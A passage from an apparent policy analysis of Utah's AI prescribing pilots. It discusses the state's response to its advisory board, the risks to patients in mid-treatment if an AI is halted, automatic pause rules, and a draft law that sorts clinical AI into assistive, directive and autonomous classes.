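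The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said this was because the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a licensed physician reviews every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board members that their role was advisory and objected that they should have made their recommendation in a public meeting.

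The state had the better case on the narrow question of whether to halt the AI that week. The board did not cite any patient who had been harmed or any renewal that had gone wrong, and a physician still checked the AI's renewals before they went to the pharmacy. That safeguard may be weaker than the state assumed, for the reason given above about primed checks, but it still offers some protection. Neither letter discussed how a halt would have made things harder for patients waiting for renewals.

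But the board was right about the process. The state's argument works only while a physician approves every renewal, so it would no longer apply in the later stages, when failing to stop the system would do the most harm. By then, somebody other than the office that arranged the pilot should be able to demand at least a temporary return to physician review of every renewal. KUER reports that Alan Smith, the board's chair, had said at a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". An agreed trigger, such as a set number of serious disagreements in a month, would address that fear better than a promise that the office has the authority to act.

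The state has since involved the board more, but the board still cannot suspend anything. A working group of board members now meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) covers the October pilots that came with this change.

### Patients in the middle of treatment

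The Doctronic agreement makes no provision for patients who are part-way through treatment when the pilot ends. Their tablets will run out, and suddenly stopping the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban can lead to a stroke. Suddenly stopping a beta blocker such as metoprolol can cause chest pain or a heart attack. All three drugs are on Doctronic's list, as is loratadine, an allergy tablet that patients can safely stop taking.

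Suppose 3,000 patients depend on the AI, each with a 30-day supply, and their renewal dates are spread evenly. After a halt, 100 would run out every day. At 15 minutes per patient, renewing their prescriptions by hand would take 25 hours of physician time a day. With 90-day supplies, 33 patients would run out each day, requiring about eight hours. Longer renewals make a halt much easier to manage, but a wrong renewal also goes three times as long before anyone reviews it.

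Doctronic's physicians could do some of this work. Its proposal mentions more than 100 in Utah and video visits at $39. Patients who cannot pay for a video visit or do not want one would have to find another doctor, and all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas that are short of primary care physicians. The agreement could have required the company to keep enough physicians on call to renew every patient's medicine once after a halt, starting with the drugs that are dangerous to stop.

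Patients who received a wrong renewal before the halt need attention even sooner. Staff would have to find them in the log. The company has promised to record every decision point and make the record available for review, and to keep patient data no longer than continuity of care and quality assurance require. That limit protects privacy, but the agreement should also set a minimum period for keeping the records an investigator would need.

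Legion's patients are in a similar position, since stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary, Legion's AI must hand a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Switching the AI off would also stop this screening, so a plain renewal form would be a poor replacement. The fallback should at least ask the same questions.

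### An automatic pause for acne prescriptions

The newest agreements come closest to a proper pause control. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Nolla and Expect Fitness must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. This triggers an immediate pause of the autonomous functions, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The rule therefore sets the trigger and the safe state in advance, and no committee has to approve the pause.

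It is less clear when the pause begins. If the report triggers it, the AI could keep prescribing for up to 24 hours after the event, which at ten prescriptions an hour would be 240 prescriptions. The company should pause the AI first and report afterwards. The rule as described also does not specify who judges whether an event is severe or what must happen before the AI can prescribe autonomously again.

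These gaps matter little for Nolla. Its AI may prescribe only creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, and not to minors or pregnant patients. Waiting a week for a cream will not seriously harm these patients. Oddly, they are protected by the better pause rule, while people on blood thinners rely on a contract that lacks that rule. The state probably learned from its first agreement. If so, it should add the new rule to the old pilots.

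The return to full review also becomes harder as a pilot succeeds. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and has reached the last stage, in which physicians check 10% of them. A pause would raise their work from 100 reviews a month to 1,000, or to 2,000 if the original rule of two physicians applied again. A company that had reduced its staff for the lighter stage could not do this immediately, and patients would wait. At each stage, the state could ask for proof that the company still has access to enough physicians to return to full review.

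### Utah's draft law

Utah may soon replace these separate agreements with a general law. On 24 November 2026 the office posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, which it describes as open to change. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. With an assistive system, a licensed provider decides on every clinical action. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the case afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

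The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating each output for the specific patient before the output reaches that patient, and it lists five things that do not count as meaningful review. By that definition, Doctronic's AI would be assistive in its first stage if the physicians actually evaluate each renewal. Once the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, it would be directive or autonomous, depending on the protocol.

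These classes would be a natural basis for rules on stopping, because a provider is already there to carry on when an assistive system halts, but the company has to find one when a directive or autonomous system does. The written protocol for a directive system could therefore state which person on duty may pause it, how many days of medicine patients must have in hand, and who decides on the restart.
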